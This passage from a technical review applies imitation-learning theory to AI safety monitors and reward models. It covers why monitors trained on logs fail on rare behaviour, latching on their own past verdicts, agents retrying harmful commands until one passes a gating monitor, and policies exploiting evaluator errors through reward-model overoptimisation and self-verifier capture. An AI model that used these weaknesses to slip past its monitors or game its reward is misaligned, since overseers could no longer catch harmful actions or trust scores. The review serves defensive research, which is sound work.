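The two policies in each bracket differ only at step $t$, in a state that the learner reached by itself. The cost changes only if the learner disagrees with the expert there, and it rises by at most $u$, because the expert controls every later step. Summing the $T$ brackets gives a bound of $uT\varepsilon$. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and doesn't grow with $T$. If some mistakes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is then $T^2\varepsilon$.

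*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) restates both theorems but prints the learner's state distribution in both conditions. This appears to be a slip, since the original $T^2\varepsilon$ theorem uses the expert's states, as does the paper's later application of it. The printed theorem is still true, because $u$ can't exceed $T$ and so the $uT\varepsilon$ bound implies it. But a reader might wrongly conclude that measuring the error rate on the learner's own states guarantees only the quadratic bound, when it gives the better $uT\varepsilon$ bound.

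The quadratic bound isn't just the result of a loose proof. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence and receives the previous output as an input. In training it receives the correct previous output, and in use it receives its own. The expected number of mistakes can then reach

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

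With 100 steps and a training error rate of 0.001, the expected number of mistakes is about 4.7, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

### Three regimes

Cloned policies often work well in practice, so the worst case can't be typical. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes by whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and how much of the learner's behaviour the demonstrations cover.

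In the easy regime, the learner's model class contains the expert's policy (the expert is "realizable"). With enough data, the learner's error approaches zero, so there is nothing to compound. Spencer and colleagues think that the standard benchmarks fall in this regime. With 25 demonstrations, a cloned policy scored 5,349 on a simulated walking task, against the expert's 5,496, and both scored the full 500 points for balancing a pole. The cloned policy fell further short of the expert on a four-legged robot task (3,353 against 4,186), though scores on that task varied a lot.

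In the hard regime, the model class doesn't contain the expert's policy, and the learner can reach states that the expert never visits. Some error is unavoidable, and an error can lead to a state for which there are no examples. A drone pilot who never flies close to a tree, for example, provides no record of how to get away from one. The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound is then the best general guarantee, unless the expert labels states that the learner has reached, as in the DAgger algorithm of Ross and colleagues.

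Between these lies what Spencer and colleagues call the Goldilocks regime. The model class still doesn't contain the expert's policy, but the expert visits every state the learner will visit, at least occasionally. The density ratio between the learner's states and the expert's then has an upper limit, $C$. If $C$ is 5, no state is more than five times as common under the learner as under the expert. The learner's error rate on its own states is therefore at most $C\varepsilon$, and putting this into the $uT\varepsilon$ bound gives $TCu\varepsilon$. Since the quadratic bound also holds, the extra cost is at most

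$$\min(TCu\varepsilon,\ T^2\varepsilon).$$

Take a session of 100 steps with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $u = 1$ and $C = 5$:

| Where the error rate was measured | What is known about coverage | Bound | Largest extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's states | Nothing | $T^2\varepsilon$ | 10 |
| Expert's states | Density ratio of at most 5 | $TCu\varepsilon$ | 0.5 |
| Learner's own states | Not needed | $uT\varepsilon$ | 0.1 |

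So the same test result of one error in a thousand can come with guarantees that differ by a factor of 100. Good coverage also helps less when mistakes are hard to undo. If one mistake can do 20 steps' worth of damage ($u = 20$), the bound for the Goldilocks regime rises to 10, the same as when coverage is unknown.

Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real problems belong to the Goldilocks regime, and propose using a simulator to correct for the density ratio. Their experiments can't confirm that suspicion because they all fell into the easy regime.

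### From policies to monitors

These theorems are about policies that act. Applying them to monitors is an inference, and neither group of researchers tested it.

An agent proposes a command and a gating monitor allows or blocks it. What happens next depends on both, so they can be treated as one joint policy. The expert is the same agent supervised by an ideal reviewer, so the two pairs behave differently only when the monitor's verdict differs from the reviewer's. The bounds then apply to the agent and monitor together, where $\varepsilon$ is how often the monitor and the reviewer disagree, and $u$ is the largest extra cost of one wrong verdict if the reviewer takes over straight afterwards. The agent's own policy has to stay fixed, and for the short proof above the reviewer must always give the same verdict in the same situation.

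A team that tests its monitor on sessions supervised by human reviewers measures $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states. Unless the team knows something about coverage, it can rely only on the quadratic bound. Logs of an agent that ran without any monitor don't match either distribution, because nobody blocked anything in them, so neither theorem applies directly to an error rate measured on those logs.

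Suppose, for example, that a monitor normally misjudges 0.1% of commands and that each session has 100 commands. After the monitor's first error, the session goes in a direction that the training data hardly cover, and the error rate rises to 20% for the remaining commands. The monitor would then make about 1.05 errors per session on average, roughly ten times the 0.1 expected from the ordinary error rate. About 90% of sessions would have no errors and the rest would average about 11, so an operator who checked only a handful of sessions could easily miss the problem.

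A passive monitor's errors add up but don't compound, because its verdicts don't affect what the system does or which states it reaches. A monitor with an error rate of 0.1% on the current system's behaviour therefore makes an average of 0.1 mistakes per 100 steps.

For a gating monitor, $u$ depends on the kind of mistake. Wrongly blocking a file edit may add a few extra steps, while wrongly allowing an agent to delete the only backup may ruin the session. Anthropic's limit on repeated refusals keeps a mistaken monitor from disrupting the session for long, but it doesn't help once the monitor has allowed a harmful command.

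### Latching

A monitor's errors can also feed back through its own inputs. Spencer and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose policy receives its previous action as an input. Human drivers who are braking usually keep braking for a while, so the previous action predicts the next one very well, and a policy trained on recordings of these drivers learns to rely on it. When the policy brakes by mistake, that action leads it to brake again, and the car stays stopped, a failure known as latching.

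The same could happen to a monitor that takes as an input whether it flagged the previous action. Suppose that the agent in the earlier example, which took 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, took the harmful ones in ten separate runs of ten. In the training data, the monitor's input is the human label for the previous action. A monitor that repeated this input would be wrong only at the first action of each run and the first action after it. It would miss 10 harmful actions and wrongly flag 10 harmless ones, so its precision and recall would both be 90% and its accuracy 99.8%.

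In use, the input is the monitor's own previous verdict. The monitor starts with no alarm, repeats "no alarm" 10,000 times and misses all 100 harmful actions. If a glitch sets off one alarm, the monitor flags every action from then on. The test did not reveal either failure because the test data supplied the correct previous label at every step.

A passive monitor's verdicts don't change the agent's behaviour, but its errors can still compound if those verdicts affect its own later inputs. The claim that a passive monitor's errors add up without compounding therefore holds only if its inputs contain nothing derived from its earlier verdicts. A gating monitor that reads an agent's whole execution trace may receive such information without anyone intending it, because the trace includes the monitor's own refusals.

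Real monitors would rarely copy the last alarm so completely, because they also see the current command and training would give it some weight. That weight depends on how often the command and the last label point to different verdicts in the training data, which seldom happens in long runs of similar labels.

### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

Researchers disagree about why learners come to depend on such inputs. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) blame what they call causal misidentification, in which the learner mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. In their example, a car's camera records both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The cloned policy learns to brake when the light is on. A policy trained on the same images with the dashboard covered drives better, although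 it has less information.

They tested this by adding the expert's previous action to the input in several simulated tasks. In the Atari games, a small number in the corner of the screen showed the previous action. All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but the ones given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never matched them. In Pong, including the previous action improved the validation loss but lowered the score in play.

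De Haan and colleagues also reproduce a result by Wang and colleagues from a realistic driving game. A policy given the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without them (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). When it drove the car, it covered about half as much distance as the other policy and had nearly twice as many collisions (an average of 6.5 against 3.4), although the number of collisions varied widely.

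Spencer and colleagues agree that these failures occur but dispute the causal explanation, which treats the previous state and action as a confounder, a hidden common influence that produces a misleading correlation. They reply that the learner can observe these variables in the experiments, so they aren't hidden. Behavioural cloning would learn the right policy if it had unlimited data covering every combination of state and action, and a model class that contained the expert's policy. Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to covariate shift combined with limited data or a misspecified model. When they used stronger optimisation and different model classes to repeat experiments in which cloning had reportedly done badly, cloning produced reasonable results.

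They concede that de Haan and colleagues are right when something that influenced the expert is missing from the data. In that case, the learner can fail even with unlimited data.

Later work still uses the causal account. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses "copycat problem" to mean a learner's reliance on the previous action, which it treats as a widespread special case of causal confusion. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) change a system's starting state to find out which inputs can safely be hidden from the learner.

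Both accounts describe the same defect in the monitor that repeats its last alarm. Spencer and colleagues would point out that the training data contain too few cases in which the last label and the current command disagree, and de Haan and colleagues that the last alarm doesn't make a command harmful. De Haan and colleagues' idea of an intervention also suggests an easy test that works whichever account is correct. The test gives the monitor the same command twice, once with the last alarm switched on and once with it off. The correct answer is the same both times, so if the verdict changes, the monitor relies on an input that it should ignore.

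Missing information probably matters more for monitors than for the benchmarks in this dispute. A human reviewer may label a command after seeing how the session ended or reading the user's complaint. The monitor has neither piece of information when it must decide, and a larger log of the same kind won't provide it.

### A challenge to the quadratic bound

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that, under certain conditions, learning from a fixed set of demonstrations doesn't get much harder as sessions get longer. For more than a decade, researchers had taken the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound as evidence of the opposite.

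Their result is consistent with the bound of Ross and colleagues, which still holds for any given $\varepsilon$. It shows that deriving a total cost from $n$ demonstrations by way of a per-step error rate can waste information. The $T^2\varepsilon$ proof assumes the worst-case spread of mistakes. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, up to 10% of sessions could contain a mistake, one in each, and the extra cost could be as high as 10. If all the mistakes fell in the same 0.1% of sessions, the extra cost would be at most $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$.

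Foster and colleagues therefore look directly at the probability that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a session. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, this probability is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, since both follow the same path until they disagree. The change from the expert's states to the learner's then costs nothing. They also show that training with the logarithmic loss, the one in the formula for behavioural cloning above, controls this probability. With $n$ demonstrated sessions and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the extra cost is at most

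$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $R$ is the largest possible total cost of a session.

For a million candidate policies, 10,000 sessions, $\delta = 0.05$ and a maximum cost of 100, the bound is about 1.4. If session length and maximum cost both double, the bound doubles, whereas under the older analysis it would quadruple. If the maximum cost stays the same, as when only the final outcome counts, session length doesn't affect the bound.

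The result depends on several assumptions:

- The set $\Pi$ must contain the expert's policy.
- The learner must use the same parameters at every step. If it has a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth can return.
- The expert must be deterministic. With an expert who acts partly at random, the number of sessions needed can grow with $T^2$ in the worst case, even for methods that let the learner consult the expert during training.

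Most monitors use the same parameters at every step, but the other two conditions look doubtful. Human reviewers disagree with one another, so as a group they are not deterministic. A monitor that must judge every command before it runs is often smaller than the best available model, or sees less of the session than the reviewer did, so its model class may not contain the reviewer's rule.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by giving the learner the same network architecture as the expert, so that it could represent the expert's policy. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, longer sessions didn't noticeably increase the learner's shortfall. In a task that required closing brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with the length of the sequence. The researchers attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex as sequences get longer.

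They also consider model classes that don't contain the expert's policy. If the best candidate has an error rate of $\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$ per step on the expert's states, and training counts errors instead of using the logarithmic loss, the bound again includes a term proportional to $RT\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$. When each step can add up to 1 to $R$, this term is $T^2\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$, which can't be improved in general. Under a stricter measure of how far the model class is from the expert, the logarithmic loss still gives a bound that depends on session length only through $R$.

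### Work since 2024

Later research has mostly examined cases where these assumptions fail. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), a language model trained with the logarithmic loss produces worse output as sequences get longer if it is misspecified, but not if it can represent the true distribution.

Errors can compound much more severely when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for a broad class of simple imitation methods, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and that longer demonstrations don't help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) adds that the guarantee of Foster and colleagues fits such tasks poorly, because it requires a closeness to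 the expert that isn't achievable in them. This objection applies to a learned controller that takes over the steering after an alarm, but less to a monitor that only allows or blocks, because the monitor has just two actions to choose from.

Experiments on language models test more directly whether the model class matters. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to turn a base model into an expert at arithmetic puzzles or mathematics problems. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate the expert, which guaranteed that the learner could represent it. Training on a fixed set of the expert's answers matched the expert's performance, and having the expert score the learner's own answers improved neither accuracy nor speed. But training on fixed answers fell well short when the learner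 had to imitate either a much stronger model on school mathematics or ready-made solutions to the puzzles.

Their theory also shows that learning from fixed demonstrations can fail even when there is only one decision, where errors cannot compound. This can happen when the expert rarely gives the kind of answer that the weaker learner can copy. A gap between a monitor's test results and its performance in use may therefore have a cause other than compounding error. For example, a small monitor trained on the verdicts of a much larger one may have trouble with the first command.

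Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that a learner that can consult the expert in states it has reached itself only needs to represent the expert's value function, not its whole policy. The value function can be much simpler than the policy if, for example, the expert often chooses arbitrarily between equally good actions. In simulated control tasks, their method based on this result outperformed behavioural cloning and DAgger, most of all when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

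The expert's knowledge matters as well as the learner's size. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) trained policies to assign patients to doctors as requests arrived at random. Interactive training helped mainly when the expert had full information, including things the learner could not know at the time. When the expert faced the same uncertainty as the learner, a single round of training on fixed demonstrations worked well. By analogy, training a monitor on a fixed log is probably riskier when reviewers label commands knowing how the session ended than when they see only what the monitor will see.

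## Why is a monitor weakest on behaviour the system rarely shows?

A monitor trained on a system's log is trained mostly on routine actions, and engineers usually test it on the same mix. The behaviour it is meant to catch may be rare in both the training and test data. In the earlier example, the monitor misjudged 180 of an agent's 10,000 actions. Suppose five of those mistakes involved the log's only deletions of a customer's backup. Correcting all five would raise the monitor's accuracy only from 98.2% to 98.25%, a difference engineers would probably attribute to chance.

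If a kind of behaviour makes up a share $q$ of the log and the monitor's error rate on the whole log is $\varepsilon$, its error rate on that behaviour can be as high as $\varepsilon/q$, or 100% if that is lower. If the behaviour never occurs in the log, $q$ is zero and the monitor's error rate on it could be anything from 0 to 100%.

*A Tutorial* (2025) introduces the theory of offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed log without acting. It distinguishes data that cover every policy from data that cover only one, and most monitors learn from the narrower kind.

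### Extrapolation error in value functions

The most detailed experiments on thin coverage concern value functions used to choose actions. A value function $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) use "extrapolation error" for unrealistic value estimates of state-action pairs missing from the data. They name three sources of this error. The data may contain nothing similar to the pair, they may contain too few of its possible outcomes, and their mix of cases differs from the mix the policy being evaluated would produce. Reweighting addresses only the third problem, which is called covariate shift.

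One bad estimate can spoil others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains this with the usual training target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose that $r$ is 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the three actions available in $s'$ are really worth 5, 4 and 1. If the log never contains the action worth 1 and the network guesses 9 for it, the target becomes 8.1 instead of 4.5. The earlier state now looks too good as well, and the error spreads backwards from there.

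Choosing the action with the highest estimated value tends to select such errors. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports that logged actions averaged about 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum permitted size, while the actions with the highest estimated value were almost always at the edge of the permitted range, where there were no data.

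Fujimoto and colleagues trained value functions for a simulated hopping robot on three kinds of log: a large and varied one, one from an expert, and one that another learner was still producing. In all three cases, the robot did much worse than the one that produced the data. When trained on the expert's log, it soon chose actions the expert never took, because its value function scored them too high. A robot that collects its own data would try such an action, get a poor result and correct the estimate.

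### The tandem experiments

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the shared log in a systematic experiment. They based it on a 1963 study by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled the movements producing it developed adequate vision.

In the tandem version, two networks of identical design learn to play an Atari game. The active network plays, and both it and the passive network learn from that experience, in the same batches and order. The networks differ only in their random starting weights. Each estimates the value of every available joystick action and normally picks the action with the highest estimate. Training lasts for 200 million steps, and the researchers regularly test the passive network by letting it play by itself.

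The passive network generally played badly, although the data it learned from were good enough to teach the active network. After 100 million steps, the two networks rated different actions highest in more than 75% of states on average across 57 games. Their value estimates tended to agree for actions the active network usually took and less so for the others. In about 12 of the games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew with training.

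Different starting weights can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in a "forked" version of the experiment, which began with a trained network and an identical copy. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data. The copy's play deteriorated rapidly in all but the easiest games. The decline was somewhat slower when the copy trained on the original's stored experience from before the fork, which included more varied actions because it came from many successive versions of the policy.

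### Low error on the log, large error off it

The forked copy was still trying to improve on the original's play, so the learning method could have been at fault. Ostrovski and colleagues therefore gave the copy the easier job of estimating the value of the original's actions. In one variant, it learned to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action. This is ordinary supervised learning, with no maximum over actions and no targets taken from the network's own estimates.

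The copy learned this well, and its error on the logged distribution fell. But its estimates for actions the original rarely took were far off, and when it chose actions by its own estimates, its play collapsed as badly as before. A freshly initialised network also predicted the logged rewards accurately but never played better than chance.

A copy can have a low average error on the original's log and still prefer the wrong action. Suppose that moving left is worth 10, moving right is worth 6, and the original moves right 1% of the time. If the copy correctly values left at 10 but values right at 11, its average error on the log is only 0.05, yet it prefers right every time.

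### Which cause matters most?

Ostrovski and colleagues tested three suspects: bootstrapping, the data distribution and function approximation.

Bootstrapping means training a network towards targets that contain its own estimates, as in the formula above. In a test of its effect, the passive network received exactly the same targets as the active one. The overestimation disappeared, but the performance gap shrank only a little. Since the gap also appears in the supervised test, bootstrapping seems to make the problem worse without being its main cause.

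The evidence on the data distribution is stronger. When the active network took more random actions, the passive network's performance came closer to the active one's. Making the game itself random, so that it sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, made little difference, presumably because this added few new actions to the log. A larger store of past experience mostly delayed the decline. Additional training on the same data made the passive network worse, so too little training was not the problem.

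Function approximation means using a network that has to generalise across cases, instead of a table with a separate entry for each. When the passive network shared all but the last layer with the active network and trained only that last layer, it performed as well as the active network. The more layers it trained by itself, the worse it did. The reported results on network size are unusable because the main text links wider networks to a smaller performance gap and deeper ones to a larger gap, while the appendix states the reverse.

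The last two causes work together. Where data are missing, nothing constrains the network's estimates, and it fills them in from cases that may be only superficially similar. In a further test, the passive network learned to copy the active network's estimates for every action, including those not taken. This greatly reduced the gap and closed it in some games. For someone building a monitor, this suggests asking reviewers about actions the agent could have taken as well as the one it took.

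### How much of its own data does the learner need?

The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive network's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared when half did.

Later experiments confirm the effect but differ on its size. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, had the passive network play 10% of the time in 55 Atari games and trained both networks on the same combined data. The passive one still did significantly worse. Since the data were identical, the difference came from how much of the data showed the consequences of each network's own choices, not from how much the data covered overall.

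*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 31 robot and game tasks with DreamerV3, a system that learns to predict its environment and practises inside those predictions. Passive learners again often did worse. In a maze, the active learner's final route went through places it had visited a median of 650 times in training. For the two kinds of passive learner, the medians were 55 and 37, and neither reached the goal. Training on the later, more expert half of the log worsened the results, because skilled play covers fewer situations.

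About 10% of self-generated data was enough to restore performance on many of these tasks. An automatic rule that collected new data only when the system's prediction error in fresh sessions exceeded 1.35 times its error on the log needed less than 6% on average. There were exceptions, including a simplified Space Invaders in which a passive learner did well without any data of its own. These exceptions weaken a conjecture by Ostrovski and colleagues that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution.

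### What carries over to monitors

Unlike a passive monitor, the passive network in these experiments took control when tested, so its errors could compound, and it picked the action with the highest estimate, which favours overrated actions. The collapse in game scores is therefore weak evidence of how badly a passive monitor would perform, and the proportions of 10% or 50% should not be taken as guidelines for its training data.

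The supervised test applies much better to monitors. A failure predictor trained on the outcomes of whole attempts has almost the same task as the forked copy, and it can also have low error on the log but large errors elsewhere. That part of the result doesn't depend on the network choosing actions.

A gating monitor lies in between, because a blocked agent may search for an alternative. The monitor in the running example misses 40% of harmful actions. If an agent tries three versions of a harmful command and the monitor's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.6^3$, or 78%. Training a language model against a reward model is a similar but far more thorough search for the reward model's errors.

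Pessimism, a popular remedy for value functions, suits monitors less well. It gives low estimates to anything the data cover poorly, so that the system keeps to familiar actions. *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (2026) gives an extreme example, a value function that is exact for every covered state-action pair and zero for all others. If the log includes the best action in each covered state, a system that follows this function can act perfectly in those states. A monitor built this way would treat every unfamiliar action as equally bad. Suppose that in the running example, 20 of the 40 missed harmful actions and 198 unflagged harmless ones are of unfamiliar kinds. Flagging all 218 would raise recall from 60% to 80% but lower precision from 30% to 19%.

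Atari networks are also trained from scratch, whereas many monitors start from a large pretrained model whose training data included text about deleted backups. Pretraining should help with rare behaviour, but tests on robots show that it isn't always enough.

### Evidence from evaluators in use

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested a released robot model, fine-tuned from a video model, that both chooses actions and estimates their chance of success. It succeeded 98.4% of the time on one set of tasks. The researchers then altered successful action sequences and ran them to see which ones failed. The model's estimate was above 0.5 for 79% of the 484 failures, and its average estimate was almost the same for failures (0.601) as for successes (0.603). Only 26% of the 53 failures from demonstrations missing from its training data got an estimate above 0.5,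 but those 53 came from just three demonstrations. On another set of tasks the model made the opposite mistake, with estimates of 0.5 or less for nearly all the successes.

The training data contained 300 failures in 2,000 records, but showing them to the model more often left the 79% almost unchanged. Collecting new failures was slow, and 8,000 runs of the policy produced only 238. Two of the ten tasks accounted for 62% of these, and one task produced none.

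Xu and colleagues also prove a result that may explain why the model ignores actions. If a policy always takes the same action in a given situation, a predictor that ignores the action can fit the log just as well as one that uses it. For example, if an agent always deletes temporary files when the disk is full, a monitor could learn that any action is safe when the disk is full. It would make no mistakes on the log, but would then allow the agent to delete the backups. The proof shows only that a monitor can fit the log and still make this mistake. A network may still avoid it by learning from related situations.

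*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest test of a gating monitor. Its evaluator predicts whether a robot arm's next movement will spill an open bag of sweets, and a filter corrects unsafe movements. The usual training data come from a cautious backup policy, which may never grasp the bag, so the evaluator learns little about the movements it will have to assess. With an evaluator trained this way, the filter permitted erratic movements and the arm spilled sweets in 20% of trials. An evaluator trained on equal amounts of data from the cautious policy and the working policy did better, although the paper shows only ten trials of each.

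A larger model may not make up for a lack of failures in the training data. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, finds that larger evaluators score much like smaller ones from the same series. It attributes their weaknesses partly to training mostly on successful demonstrations and artificial failures. The choice of data can matter more than the amount. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts whether a walking robot could stop safely. Trained on 30 recorded runs, with data collection aimed at critical situations, it judged unsafe states more accurately than a monitor trained on 30 uniformly sampled runs, and about as accurately as one trained on 54.

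## What happens to a reward model or verifier as the policy it scores keeps training?

A reward model or verifier usually becomes less reliable as a policy trains on its scores, because training favours outputs that the evaluator overrates. Any change of policy can produce outputs unlike the evaluator's training data, but training a language model on a reward model's scores moves it mostly towards errors that raise its score. By contrast, when a robot enters a new warehouse, its failure predictor may be too optimistic about some unfamiliar objects and too pessimistic about others.

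The correct labels usually stay the same, because whether an answer is right, or a picture matches its description, doesn't depend on which policy produced it.

### Why training finds the evaluator's errors

Let $q(x,y)$ be the true quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $e(x,y)$ be the evaluator's error, so that its score is $r = q + e$. Developers often penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point, $\pi_0$. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, multiplied by a strength $\beta$. The policy with the best balance of score and penalty is

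$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{q(x,y)/\beta}\, e^{e(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula treats quality and error in the same way. If $\beta$ is 1, an undeserved extra point makes an answer about 2.7 times as common relative to the others, exactly as a deserved point would.

Suppose that a language model gives three kinds of answer to a prompt. Ordinary answers have a true quality of 5 and good ones have a quality of 7, and the evaluator scores both correctly. One answer in a thousand has a quality of only 2, but the evaluator gives it a 9. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation:

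| Strength of optimisation ($1/\beta$) | Ordinary | Good | Overrated | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting policy) | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 53% | 44% | 3% | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 20% | 80% | 8.6 | 3.0 |

The evaluator was almost perfect on the starting policy's answers, and moderate optimisation improved them. Under stronger optimisation, the policy came to give mostly answers that the evaluator misjudged, which had been rare at the start. In this model, average quality changes with the strength of optimisation at a rate of $\mathrm{Cov}(r,q)$, the covariance of score and quality among the policy's current answers. Quality therefore improves as long as better answers tend to get higher scores, and declines once they tend to get lower ones.

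In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every new policy would have been expensive. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, optimised a language model against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, an effect known as reward-model overoptimisation. Because they treated the gold model's scores as the truth, the experiment can't reveal errors that the gold model and the proxies share.

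### Frozen evaluators

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied a frozen evaluator while training image generators that can also interpret images. The generator produces a picture in an internal numerical form, and the reward is how strongly the same model would answer "Yes" when asked whether the picture matches the prompt. In the frozen version of the experiment, training changed the generator, but the reward always came from the original weights.

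An outside panel of three image-scoring models, which shared no weights with the generator, scored the same pictures. The frozen evaluator's rankings were similar to the panel's at first, with a rank correlation of 0.76, but the correlation fell to 0.18 after 2,000 training steps. By then, the evaluator's average score had risen in all five runs, while the panel's had fallen. The generator's score on GenEval, a benchmark of how well pictures match their prompts, started at 49.5 and fell by 7.6 points.

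A falling correlation can exaggerate the problem, because two judges will agree less about a set of pictures that are all of similar quality. But three human raters also saw the decline when they compared pictures for 100 prompts without knowing which model had made them. When they had a preference, they chose the original generator's picture as the better match to the prompt 68% of the time. They had no detectable preference for either model's rendering quality.

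The damaged pictures looked normal. A cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van. By a statistical measure of typicality, the pictures stayed within the range of the original model's ordinary output, so screening for unusual outputs would not have caught the problem.

A fixed test set would also have missed the evaluator's declining accuracy on the policy's current pictures. Before training, Chen and Pan collected 300 prompts, each with one matching and one mismatched picture. The frozen evaluator ranked the matching picture higher 81% of the time, and this figure stayed constant throughout the experiment because neither the evaluator nor the pictures changed.

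A correlation of 0.18 is still positive, so the simple model above predicts that more optimisation would help. One possible reason it didn't is that training compares pictures made for the same prompt, while the correlation seems to cover pictures for many prompts. An evaluator can tell easy prompts from hard ones and still prefer the wrong picture for each prompt.

Evidence from mathematics suggests the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) train language models on problems without an answer key. The model answers each problem 64 times, and the most common answer becomes a provisional label. If fewer than 40% of the answers agree, the model acts as a verifier, checking the most common answers by substituting them back into the problem.

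In one test, the generator kept learning while the verifier stayed frozen. On AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, the resulting model solved 9.8% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 18.2% when the verifier trained too. Its chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts was 28.8%, below both the 47.0% achieved when the verifier trained too and the untrained model's 31.6%. The frozen verifier's error rate rose above 35%.

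Li and colleagues attribute the verifier's errors to a mismatch in ability, since the generator improved while the verifier stayed at the level of the original model. The generator may also have learned to give wrong answers that the verifier accepted. That exploitation should mainly increase wrongful acceptances, while a verifier that can't follow better solutions should also reject more correct ones. The reported error rate combines both kinds of error, so we can't use it to separate the two explanations.

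Frozen evaluators don't always fail during a normal training run. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords. A separate, frozen language model graded each answer against a checklist, and the reward was the share of items passed. The researchers measured progress with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a simple program can check.

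| Source of the reward | IFEval after 200 steps | IFEval after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed verifier, 20 billion parameters | 82.4 | 84.2 |
| Fixed verifier, 120 billion parameters | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| Exact rule-based checker | 87.2 | 88.9 |

The untrained model scored 73.9. Both verifiers made many mistakes that the policy could have exploited. On the untrained model's answers, the smaller one approved about 28% of unmet requirements. Yet the scores kept rising, and the smaller verifier's shortfall against the exact checker hardly changed, from 4.8 points after 200 steps to 4.7 after 500. The larger verifier's shortfall grew slightly, from 3.2 to 3.9 points.

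Checklists may have helped by making the reward depend on several specific questions instead of one general impression. The verifiers were also much better than the policy at following instructions. But the reported results cover only the best learning rate for each setting, and a longer run could still have ended in a decline. When a fixed copy of the untrained model acted as the verifier, the score after 200 steps was 73.8, essentially unchanged by training.

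### Evaluators that share weights with the policy

If one model both produces outputs and scores them, training the policy also changes the evaluator. Chen and Pan call it self-verifier capture when a model's score for its own outputs rises while independently measured quality falls. This happened even with a frozen evaluator, but it was worse when the policy and evaluator shared weights. With shared weights, GenEval scores fell by 9.4 points, compared with 7.6 for the frozen evaluator, and human raters preferred the original pictures in 74% of the comparisons they decided, compared with 68%.

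The evaluator's judgement also deteriorated. On the 300 fixed pairs, the share in which it ranked the right picture higher fell from 81% to 63%. The training rule treated each score as a fixed number, so it did not directly push the evaluator to give higher scores. The evaluator changed only as a side effect of changes to the generator.

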